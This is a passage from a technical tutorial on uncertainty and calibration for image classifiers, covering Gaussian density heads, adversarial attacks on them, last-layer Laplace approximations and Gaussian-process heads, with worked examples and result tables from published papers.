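A softmax of these scores gives the class probabilities. The determinant $|\Sigma_k|$ reflects how widely the class spreads. The last term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $h$ lies from the class mean relative to the spread in each direction. Its quadratic part, $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}h$, cancels in the softmax only if all classes share one covariance, as derived earlier, and a linear layer has no such term.

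The quadratic term matters when classes differ in spread. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 in both of two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. The Gaussian head gives A a probability of 0.75 at 0, and gives B 0.95 at both −3 and 3. A linear layer cannot favour B on both sides and A in the middle, so the best it can do is 0.5 everywhere. (A deep backbone can often reshape the features until a linear layer is enough, so the gain in a real network may be small.)

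### Why class probabilities are not enough

Separate covariances do not prevent overconfidence far from the data. At 10, the head in this example is almost certain of class B, although only about one B example in a thousand lies that far from the mean. The remedy is to add a background density $b$ to the denominator of Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{\pi_k\,p(h \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p(h \mid j) + b}$$

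The probabilities of the known classes sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the input belongs to none of them. The background works like the "other" class in the earlier example of two classes with means −1 and 1. There, a constant background of 0.001 accounts for nearly all the probability at $x = 10$ but only 0.4% at $x = 1$.

With one feature, the exact value of $b$ matters little. The background overtakes the known classes at about $x = 4.3$, and dividing $b$ by ten moves that point only to 4.9. Choosing $b$ by hand becomes impractical with hundreds of features. For a Gaussian feature vector of 512 numbers, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32, so the densities of ordinary inputs typically differ by factors in the millions. Doubling all the features would also divide every density by $2^{512}$. The threshold therefore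 has to be set from data, for example at the density that 95% of held-out familiar inputs exceed.

### Fitting the densities to a finished network

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted Gaussians to networks that others could already have trained with a softmax. They computed the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored an input by its distance to the nearest class:

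$$M(x) = \max_k \; -(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

Assigning each image to the nearest class by this measure was about as accurate as the softmax. Adding a class requires computing its mean and updating the covariance, but no retraining.

The classes share a covariance matrix partly because there are usually too few examples to fit a separate one for each class, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. CIFAR-100, for instance, has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix estimated from 500 vectors of 512 numbers has no inverse.

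The table shows how well these scores separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), using a 34-layer ResNet. Input adjustment changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and the increase tends to be larger for familiar images. The "several layers" version also fits Gaussians to earlier layers and takes a weighted sum of the scores.

| Score | FPR@95 | AUROC |
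|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, input adjustment | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The density alone accepted almost half of the house numbers as familiar. ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts the input but keeps a softmax score, accepted only 13.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the additions, and less of it from replacing the softmax score with a distance.

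*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) drops both additions and changes the backbone instead, as described below under feature collapse. Its method, DDU, gives each class its own covariance and uses the total density $\sum_k \pi_k\,p(h \mid k)$ to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but keeps the trained softmax for the class probabilities. The table compares DDU with a plain softmax and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny-ImageNet.

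| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE after temperature scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 95.98% | 0.85% | 88.4% |
| | DDU | 95.97% | 0.85% | 91.1% |
| | Ensemble | 96.59% | 0.76% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 80.26% | 4.62% | 81.5% |
| | DDU | 80.98% | 4.10% | 83.1% |
| | Ensemble | 82.79% | 3.32% | 83.0% |

DDU uses a single network and recognised unfamiliar images as well as the ensemble did. The density cannot have affected the ECE, because the class probabilities still come from the softmax. The small improvement in ECE on CIFAR-100 must come from the changed backbone or from chance.

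A second experiment shows why the two outputs should stay separate. Mukhoti and colleagues let a network choose which handwritten digits people should label for it, from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing digits with uncertain softmax probabilities mostly selects ambiguous ones, from which the network learns little, and accuracy peaked at about 50%. Accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels when the network chose digits with low density instead.

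Results were much weaker on ImageNet. The unfamiliar data was ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from other classes. With a ResNet-50 that had 74.8% accuracy and an ECE of 2.1%, DDU's AUROC was 59%. Softmax entropy scored 51%, hardly better than guessing.

### BACON: one angle per class

Kee, Rice and colleagues (2024), in *The Bayesian Confidence (BACON) Estimator for Deep Neural Networks*, used a simpler description of the features. For each class $j$, BACON computes the angle $\phi_j$ between the feature vector and that class's weight vector in the last layer. A small angle usually goes with a large logit. The method then fits a distribution $p_j$ to this angle among validation examples of class $j$ and computes

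$$P(j) = \frac{w_j\,p_j(\phi_j)}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(\phi_i)}$$

where $w_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the data. Although BACON uses Bayes' rule, its formula has the same flaw as the ML layer, because each class's likelihood refers to a different angle. Angles also ignore the length of the feature vector, which Pearce and colleagues found tends to be shorter for unfamiliar images.

Kee and colleagues tested 30 trained copies of each of two networks on CIFAR-10, with extra dogs and fewer cats in the test set. Besides ECE, they measured the adaptive calibration error (ACE), which puts the same number of predictions in each bin and uses the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one. The BACON figures below use equal class weights.

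| Network accuracy | Measure | Softmax | Temperature-scaled softmax | BACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 85% | ECE | 7.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| about 85% | ACE | 5.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| about 95% | ECE | 2.0% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| about 95% | ACE | 2.5% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

BACON beat the unscaled softmax in three of the four comparisons but lost to the temperature-scaled softmax in three of four. At 95% accuracy, BACON's ECE was nine times that of the temperature-scaled softmax, because BACON was underconfident in many of its less certain predictions.

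Setting the weights to the true class shares lowered ACE to 0.8% for the less accurate network and 1.9% for the more accurate one, but hardly changed ECE. Kee and colleagues point out that those shares would be unknown in deployment. They also argue that confidence matters most when accuracy is low. BACON did best in that case, but it beat temperature scaling only on ACE.

### Good densities and good class boundaries

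A density that fits the features well can still give poor class probabilities. Suppose 90% of class A lies around −1 and 10% around −11, while class B lies around 1, and all three groups have variance 1. The best-fitting single Gaussian for A has mean −2 and variance 10, wide enough to cover the distant group but also to extend far into B's region. At $x = 4$, the true probability of B is above 0.999, but the Gaussian head predicts A with a confidence of 0.82. The distant group would barely affect a linear softmax trained with cross-entropy, because it is already on the correct side of the decision boundary.

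Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that a model with one Gaussian per class may be unable to maximise both the likelihood of the features and the likelihood of the labels given the features. This is why they kept the softmax.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, measured this tension in models of whole images. They scored density by the number of bits a model needs to encode each pixel value, where fewer is better. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only for density needed 3.47 bits per value but classified just 56.8% of images correctly. Giving classification more weight raised accuracy to 83.2%, but the model then needed 3.54 bits per value. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most 3.3 bits out of thousands for the whole image, so getting the class right barely affects the objective when a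 model is trained for density alone.

### Putting the density into the loss

If the network trains with the density in its loss, the backbone can learn features that suit the assumed distribution. In the Gaussian-mixture loss of Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, let $d_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$. With equal priors and true class $y$, the loss for one example is

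$$L = -\log \frac{|\Sigma_y|^{-1/2}e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y}}{|\Sigma_y|^{-1/2}e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y} + \sum_{k \ne y}|\Sigma_k|^{-1/2}e^{-d_k}} \;+\; \eta\Big(d_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_y|\Big)$$

The first part of the loss separates the classes, and the second draws each feature vector towards its own class mean. In the earlier example with class means −1 and 1, suppose a training example of the second class lies at $x = 10$. Without a margin ($\alpha = 0$), its classification loss is only two billionths, because it is much closer to its own mean than to the other. The second part, with the weight $\eta = 0.1$ that Wan and colleagues used, adds about 4, so training pulls the example towards its class mean.

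The margin $\alpha$ makes training harder by multiplying the distance to the true class by $1 + \alpha$. It probably also makes the classifier more confident, because the head can't apply the margin at test time, when the true class is unknown. For example, if $\alpha = 0.3$ and the distance terms are 2 for the true class and 3.6 for its only rival, the true class gets a probability of 0.73 during training but 0.83 at test time.

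Wan and colleagues report lower error rates but no calibration results. For a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the error fell from 23.5% with the softmax loss to 22.7% with theirs. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it fell from 6.43% to 4.96%, but the softmax figure came from an older paper, so the networks may have been trained differently. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020) presents a later version of the loss that computes the second part from the density of the whole mixture, so only the first part concerns the choice of class.

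Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the softmax from training. With a softmax, features can spread out thinly while the loss keeps falling. Their Max-Mahalanobis loss minimises the squared distance $\lVert h - \mu_y \rVert^2$ between a feature vector $h$ and its class centre $\mu_y$, which is chosen before training. The centres all have the same length and point as far apart as possible, so three centres would be 120 degrees from one another. They must stay fixed, because a network that could move them would reach zero loss by placing all features and centres at the same point.

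Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More*, extended the idea to a density over images:

$$\log p(x, y) = -\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\lVert h(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2 - \log Z$$

The constant $Z$, which makes the density add up to one over all possible images, cannot be computed directly. Treating it as fixed gives the Max-Mahalanobis loss again. The generative version instead estimates the effect of $Z$ during training. At each step it picks a class, draws a feature vector from that class's Gaussian, and alters an image (at first random noise) until the backbone maps it to that vector. Training then pulls real images towards their class centres and pushes the generated images away, which stops the network from giving every image a high density.

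The table also includes JEM, a method that trains an ordinary softmax classifier to model image density as well.

| Data | Head | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 93.6% | 4.18% |
| | Generative Max-Mahalanobis | 94.1% | 1.33% |
| SVHN | Softmax | 96.6% | 1.91% |
| | JEM | 96.7% | 2.08% |
| | Generative Max-Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 72.6% | 22.32% |
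| | JEM | 72.2% | 4.87% |
| | Generative Max-Mahalanobis | 73.9% | 7.80% |

The new head improved both accuracy and calibration over the softmax on all three datasets, although JEM was better calibrated on CIFAR-100. But Yang and colleagues compared it only with an unscaled softmax and JEM. Because the centres have equal length, the head's class probabilities simplify to a softmax of $\mu_k^\top h/\gamma^2$, which is a linear layer with fixed weights and a temperature of $\gamma^2$. They estimated $\gamma^2$ from the training data after training, so some of the calibration gain could come from this rescaling. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, a temperature-scaled softmax had an ECE of 0.85% and an accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10, though with a different training setup.

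The same model's results show why the total density is needed. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of celebrities' faces, its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.31, because it was usually higher for the faces. Its total density had an AUROC of 0.86. On house numbers, however, the total density scored 0.84, below the 0.93 scored by the confidence of an ordinary softmax network. A class-conditional density model of raw pixels scored just 0.07, because it gave nearly all house numbers a higher density than its training images.

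### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, the overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured, the features of unfamiliar inputs fall among those of a known class. This can happen because a backbone trained to separate cats from dogs may discard any information in an image that doesn't help tell them apart.

The usual countermeasure is to make the backbone roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, their feature vectors should satisfy

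$$a\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

with $a$ above zero. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

DDU encourages the backbone to preserve distances between inputs by using residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual block adds its input to its output, $x + g(x)$, and spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, the whole block changes them by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Over ten such blocks, the guaranteed range widens to between about 0.001 and 58. A backbone that compresses 3,072 pixel values into 512 features also cannot keep all inputs apart. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, accordingly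 describes the result as only approximately distance-preserving.

The experiments still suggest that the architecture matters. On ImageNet-O, the density score had an AUROC of 63% with a wide ResNet and 52% with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. The wide ResNet also had higher accuracy (76.8% vs. 72.5%) and a lower ECE (1.2% vs. 2.6%). Since the two networks differ in other ways, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

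DUQ penalises the backbone's gradients and scores each input by its closeness to the class centres. On CIFAR-10, it had an accuracy of 94.6%, an ECE of 1.55% after temperature scaling, and an AUROC of 87% on Tiny-ImageNet, all worse than the plain softmax. Its scores also fail to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is far from both centres, so it looks as unfamiliar as a photograph of a shirt.

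In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rank DDU and DUQ among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs in a single pass. They also warn that the results depend on the architecture and training details, so when adding a density head to an existing network, it is safer to test it on that network than to rely on published scores.

### Attacks on density heads

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Density heads seem well suited to stopping such attacks, because a cat image altered to be classified as a dog should still have a low density under the head's distribution for dogs.

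In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) attacked classifiers that model the pixels of each class. To detect attacks, they rejected inputs with a low total density, a low density under the predicted class, or unusual class probabilities. They concluded that these classifiers resisted attacks better than ordinary networks and detected many of them. But in the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. The classifiers were also too inaccurate for ordinary use. The fully generative models had below 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so Li and colleagues used only its images of aeroplanes and frogs.

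Wan and colleagues attacked their Gaussian-mixture network with a single step that changed every pixel of a handwritten digit. The network misclassified 82% of the altered digits, only slightly fewer than the 85% misclassified by a softmax network. It appeared far better at detecting the attacks. At the threshold where the share of attacks missed equalled the share of normal digits rejected, both were 3.1%, compared with 37.7% for the softmax network's scores. This rate rose only to 4.3% when the attack also tried to raise the density, but that attack still took only one step.

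A serious attacker would design the attack around the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Against a density head, the attacker has to obtain the wrong class and an ordinary density at once, for instance by minimising

$$-\log P(\text{wrong class} \mid x') + c\,\max\big(0,\; -\log p(x') - T\big)$$

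where $x'$ is the altered image, $c$ sets the weight of the second term, and the detector rejects images whose $-\log p(x')$ exceeds $T$.

Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect density model may fail against such attacks. In a simplified version of their example, inputs have 1,000 dimensions. Almost all of class 0 lies between distances 1 and 1.1 from the origin, with one example in 100,000 closer than that. Class 1 lies much further out, except for one example in a billion that is also within distance 1. Within that distance, class 0 is therefore 10,000 times as common as class 1.

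Suppose the model spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. This is almost correct, because nearly all the volume of a 1,000-dimensional ball is in its outer shell. But the model places only about $10^{-41}$ of class 0 in the inner ball, so it gives class 1 a probability of almost 1 there. An attacker can move almost any class 0 input into the inner ball by shifting it at most 0.1. The model then assigns the input the wrong class and a higher density than before.

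They also attacked trained models, allowing only small changes. The percentages are how often an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector succeeded undetected, for the two models tested.

| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, follows gradients | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary attack, uses no gradients | 0% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 models would have seemed safe if they had been tested with only the first attack. The boundary attack starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the original, passing through blends of the two. Blends of two digits had a low density, which blocked the attack, but blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs had a higher density than real photographs.

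Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks for thirteen published defences and broke all of them, including Li and colleagues' generative classifier and the Max-Mahalanobis loss. Most of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues also describe a technique in which the attacker picks a normal image of another class and alters the input until its features match those of that image. This technique is especially relevant to density heads, which cannot tell two images apart when their features match.

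The attacks used to test the generative Max-Mahalanobis classifier may have been too weak. Under PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.1% to 56.3% when each pixel could change by 4/255. Allowing changes eight times as large lowered it only to 55.0%. Accuracy should fall much further with changes that large, so PGD was probably missing adversarial examples that exist. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change, succeeded almost every time. It needed changes about eight times as large as for a softmax network, which may reflect some real resistance. However, neither attack, as reported, also had to keep the density high.

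## Adding weight uncertainty to a trained last layer

A Bayesian last layer keeps the ordinary linear head but averages its predictions over many plausible values of its weights. These predictions are mostly similar for inputs near the training data and can differ widely for inputs far from it, so averaging lowers confidence most where data are scarce. The Laplace approximation takes little extra computation because it starts from a finished network and leaves the backbone and the trained weights unchanged.

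### From MAP weights to an averaged prediction

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps for the last layer:

1. Train the network as usual with cross-entropy and weight decay, which gives (roughly) the MAP weights.
2. Hold the backbone fixed and compute the curvature of the total loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their MAP values.
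3. Approximate the posterior over these weights by a Gaussian centred on the MAP weights, with the inverse of the Hessian as its covariance.
4. For a new input, average the class probabilities over this Gaussian. The result is the posterior predictive.

The Gaussian in step 3 comes from a Taylor expansion of the loss around the MAP weights. The slope is zero there, so the loss nearby is approximately a constant plus a quadratic term. The posterior is proportional to the exponential of minus the loss, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian.

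With two classes, the head has one weight vector $w$ and the logit is $w^\top h$. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$ and $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of each weight, the Hessian is

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,h_i h_i^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I, \qquad \Sigma = H^{-1}$$

In the earlier classifier with a single feature $x$ and log-odds of $2x$, the MAP weight is 2. A training example at $x = 1$ has $p = 0.881$ and adds 0.105 to the curvature. An example at $x = 3$ adds only 0.022, because its prediction is already almost certain and a small change in the weight would hardly affect the loss. If all the examples together add 4 and the prior variance is 1, the curvature is 5 and the variance of the weight is 0.2. Weights between about 1.1 and 2.9 remain plausible.

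The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is close to zero when a network is very confident. If a network gives each of 50,000 training examples a probability of 0.9999, these factors add up to only about 5. The prior can then determine most of the covariance, which makes the choice of $\sigma_0^2$ important.

The full Hessian is manageable for ten classes but not for a thousand. With 512 features and 1,000 classes, the last layer has 512,000 weights, and their covariance matrix has about 260 billion entries. Daxberger and colleagues therefore recommend Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC), which approximates the Hessian by combining one matrix for the features with another for the classes. Here the two matrices have about 1.3 million entries in total. A smaller approximation that keeps only the diagonal performed significantly worse in their tests.

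### The two-class formula

If the weights follow a Gaussian, so does the logit of a new input. Its mean is $m = w_{\text{MAP}}^\top h$ and its variance is $v = h^\top \Sigma h$. The average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian has no exact formula, but there is a close approximation:

$$P(\text{class 1}) \approx \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

The approximation relies on the similarity between the sigmoid and the probit, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Averaging a probit over a Gaussian gives exactly another probit, so we can replace the sigmoid with a rescaled probit, take the average, and convert the result back to a sigmoid.

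For a mean logit of 8, the formula gives these confidences:

| Variance $v$ | Divisor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.974 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.779 |

Averaging over plausible weights lowers confidence because the sigmoid cannot exceed 1. Suppose three equally plausible weight settings give logits of −2, 8 and 18. Their probabilities are 0.12, 0.9997 and almost exactly 1, which average 0.71. This is below the 0.9997 at the mean logit of 8 because the first setting lowers the average far more than the third can raise it.

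The divisor acts as a temperature that depends on the input. Two images with the same mean logit can therefore receive different confidences, which is impossible with a single fitted temperature. Since the divisor is always positive, $m$ keeps its sign, so a two-class network's predictions and accuracy stay exactly the same.

### Why confidence levels off far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of an ordinary ReLU network approaches 1 along almost every direction away from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that adding uncertainty to only the last layer's weights can prevent this.

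Far enough out along the inputs $\alpha x$, the feature vector of a ReLU network is a linear function of $\alpha$, so $h = \alpha Ux + c$ for some fixed matrix $U$ and vector $c$. The mean logit $m$ then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The variance $v$ contains the feature vector twice and grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so its square root also grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The two growth rates cancel in the formula:

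$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}} = \frac{|w_{\text{MAP}}^\top Ux|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,(Ux)^\top\Sigma\,(Ux)}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{MAP}}\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the variance of the weights in the direction where they are most certain. For an input with $m = 8$ and $v = 100$, and ignoring $c$, moving outward has this effect:

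| Distance | $m$ | $v$ | Ordinary confidence | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8 | 100 | 0.9997 | 0.779 |
| 2× | 16 | 400 | 0.9999999 | 0.781 |
| 10× | 80 | 10,000 | 1 − 10⁻³⁵ | 0.782 |

The theorem applies to binary classifiers with a backbone built from ReLUs and other piecewise linear operations and a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. The Gaussian does not have to approximate the true posterior well. The result applies to the probit-style formula, not to the exact average. If the backbone also has no bias terms, then beyond some finite distance, confidence never exceeds the value it approaches as distance grows.

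The limit can be far above one half. In the single-feature example, the weight's variance of 0.2 gives a limit of 0.9992. A variance of 4 would lower the limit to 0.83, but also lower the confidence at $x = 1$ from the correct 0.881 to 0.777. With many features, the general bound can be almost uninformative. For 512 weights of size 0.1 and a smallest variance of 0.01, the bound is within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, though the limit along most directions may be much lower.

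*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses this weakness. It adds infinitely many ReLU features, in a form that requires little computation, so that the variance grows with the cube of the distance. The divisor then grows faster than the mean logit, and confidence falls towards one half.

Neither result provides much information about unfamiliar photographs, because these need not resemble enlarged training images. Feature collapse also remains a problem, because the layer computes $m$ and $v$ from the feature vector alone.

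### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the logits follow a joint Gaussian with means $m_k$ and variances $v_k$, and the average of the softmax again has no exact formula. The most direct method is to draw logits from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each draw and average the results. This takes little extra compute because the backbone runs only once. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the extra computation for sampling at the final softmax as negligible. Daxberger and colleagues found that sampling made predictions about 20% slower than using an approximate formula.

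The usual formula, the extended probit approximation, divides each logit $m_k$ by $\sqrt{1+\pi v_k/8}$ before the softmax, where $v_k$ is the logit's variance. For logits of 4, 1 and 2 with a variance of 10 each, the probabilities change from 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114 to 0.60, 0.16 and 0.24.

Unlike the two-class formula, the extended version can change the predicted class. Suppose the two leading logits are independent, one with mean 4 and variance 10, the other with mean 3 and variance 1. After division they are 1.80 and 2.54, so the second class wins. If there are no other classes, the two-class formula can be applied to the difference between the logits, which has mean 1 and variance 11, and it gives the first class a probability of 0.61. The reversal is therefore an error of the approximation, not a result of the uncertainty.

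Another formula, the Laplace bridge, converts the means and variances into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. If all the variances are equal, the Dirichlet's mean doesn't depend on their size. For logits of 4, 1 and 2, the top class has a mean probability of 0.74 whether the variance is 0.1 or 100, and only the spread around the mean changes. This may help explain why Daxberger and colleagues found that the bridge usually did worse than the extended probit approximation.

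### Choosing the prior variance

A larger prior variance lowers confidence on all inputs, whether near the training data or far from it, and a prior variance of zero gives the ordinary classifier. In principle, weight decay already determines the prior variance, which is $1/(N\beta)$ for $N$ training examples and weight decay $\beta$. With 50,000 examples and a weight decay of 0.0005, it is 0.04. In practice, most users tune it separately after training.

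One way is to maximise the likelihood of held-out labels. Because those inputs resemble the training set, this tends to leave the layer overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore preferred a combined objective, which Daxberger and colleagues write as

$$\max_{\sigma_0^2} \;\sum_{\text{familiar}} \log P(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unfamiliar}} \text{entropy of the class probabilities}$$

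The first term rewards good probabilities on familiar inputs, and the second rewards even probabilities on unfamiliar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.25 and used random noise images as the unfamiliar inputs. Their comparison with temperature scaling was unequal because they fitted the temperature to familiar images only.

A third method needs no held-out data. It maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation supplies an estimate:

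$$\log P(\text{labels}) \approx -L(w_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \text{constant}$$

where $L$ is the total loss, including the full negative logarithm of the prior. This is the default in the software library that Daxberger and colleagues released. The estimate expands the loss around its minimum, however, and the minimum moves when the prior changes. If the user varies $\sigma_0^2$ but keeps the old weights, the formula is no longer strictly valid.

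### Results from 2020 and 2021

Kristiadi and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared four ways of computing its class probabilities. They multiplied the pixel values of the noise images in the table by 2,000, which puts the values far outside the range of real images.

| Test images | Measure | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
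| CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| House numbers | Mean confidence | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| House numbers | AUROC | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Scaled noise | Mean confidence | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| Scaled noise | AUROC | 10.9% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |

On the scaled noise, the softmax and temperature scaling failed completely, while the last-layer method succeeded. On photographs of house numbers, the last-layer method lowered confidence a good deal but barely improved the separation from familiar images, with an AUROC 0.3 points higher than temperature scaling.

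The last-layer method failed on scaled noise when the network was a small LeNet trained to classify the ten handwritten digits. Its mean confidence was 99.9% and its AUROC was 9.6%, whereas the all-layer version had a mean confidence of 55.6% and an AUROC of 97.3%. This result contradicts Kristiadi and colleagues' statement that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data. The theorem does not cover ten classes, and even for two it allows the confidence to approach a limit close to 1.

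In the two-class experiments, the method also reduced confidence on familiar inputs, probably by too much. For the pair of digits that Kristiadi and colleagues' network confused most often, mean confidence on the test digits fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, although the predictions stayed the same. A network that separates two digits is normally right about 99% of the time, so 79.4% confidence would be severe underconfidence. The tables don't include accuracy or ECE for these experiments, so the size of the calibration error is uncertain.

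The strongest argument for the method was its speed. Fitting the last-layer Gaussian on CIFAR-10 took 23 seconds. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the softmax and 151 seconds for the all-layer version.

Daxberger and colleagues repeated the comparison with more methods. The table shows averages over three sets of unfamiliar images for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The "cautious" variant estimates the curvature from the gradients at the true training labels.

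| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace, cautious | 55.7% | 92.4% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 65.4% | 94.0% |

The cautious variant had by far the lowest confidence, but its AUROC was only 0.3 points above the softmax's. The ensemble's AUROC was 1.9 points above the softmax's, even though its confidence was higher than the cautious variant's. Here the Laplace approximation mostly lowered confidence and had little effect on which images looked unfamiliar.

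The default variant had the lowest ECE of all the methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and kept the softmax's accuracy. Daxberger and colleagues also tested it on realistic shifts in the data, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from other regions and years. On these data, it was calibrated much better than the plain softmax and about as well as temperature scaling and ensembles.

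### Gaussian-process heads

In a linear head, the mean logit keeps growing with distance, and the variance has to grow with it. A Gaussian process, by contrast, is a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs, and a kernel specifies how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With the common kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, an input at distance $d = 3$ from a training point has a similarity of 0.011. If a mean logit of 8 shrinks in the same proportion, it falls to 0.09. With a variance of 10 at that distance, the two-class formula gives a confidence of 0.51.

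The best-known head of this kind is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It works as follows:

- The head passes the feature vector $h$ through many fixed random waves, $\cos(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ never change. The products of these waves approximate the kernel.
- Training fits a linear layer on top of the waves with the usual cross-entropy loss.
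- A Laplace approximation gives the weights of that linear layer a Gaussian distribution, exactly as for an ordinary last layer.
- The backbone uses spectral normalisation, as in DDU, to reduce feature collapse.

The first and last points are linked because a head that reacts to distance helps only if distances between feature vectors reflect differences between images. SNGP therefore requires training the network with this head and constraint from the start, whereas the Laplace approximation also works on a downloaded, pretrained network. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that SNGP, like last-layer Laplace, can use either sampling or a closed-form formula at test time.

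Kristiadi and colleagues tested a related Gaussian-process head without the distance constraint. When trained on CIFAR-10, it separated house numbers from CIFAR images better than last-layer Laplace did, with an AUROC of 98.6% against 96.4%. When trained on CIFAR-100, it did far worse, at 63.1% against 80.4%.

### Whether the last layer is enough

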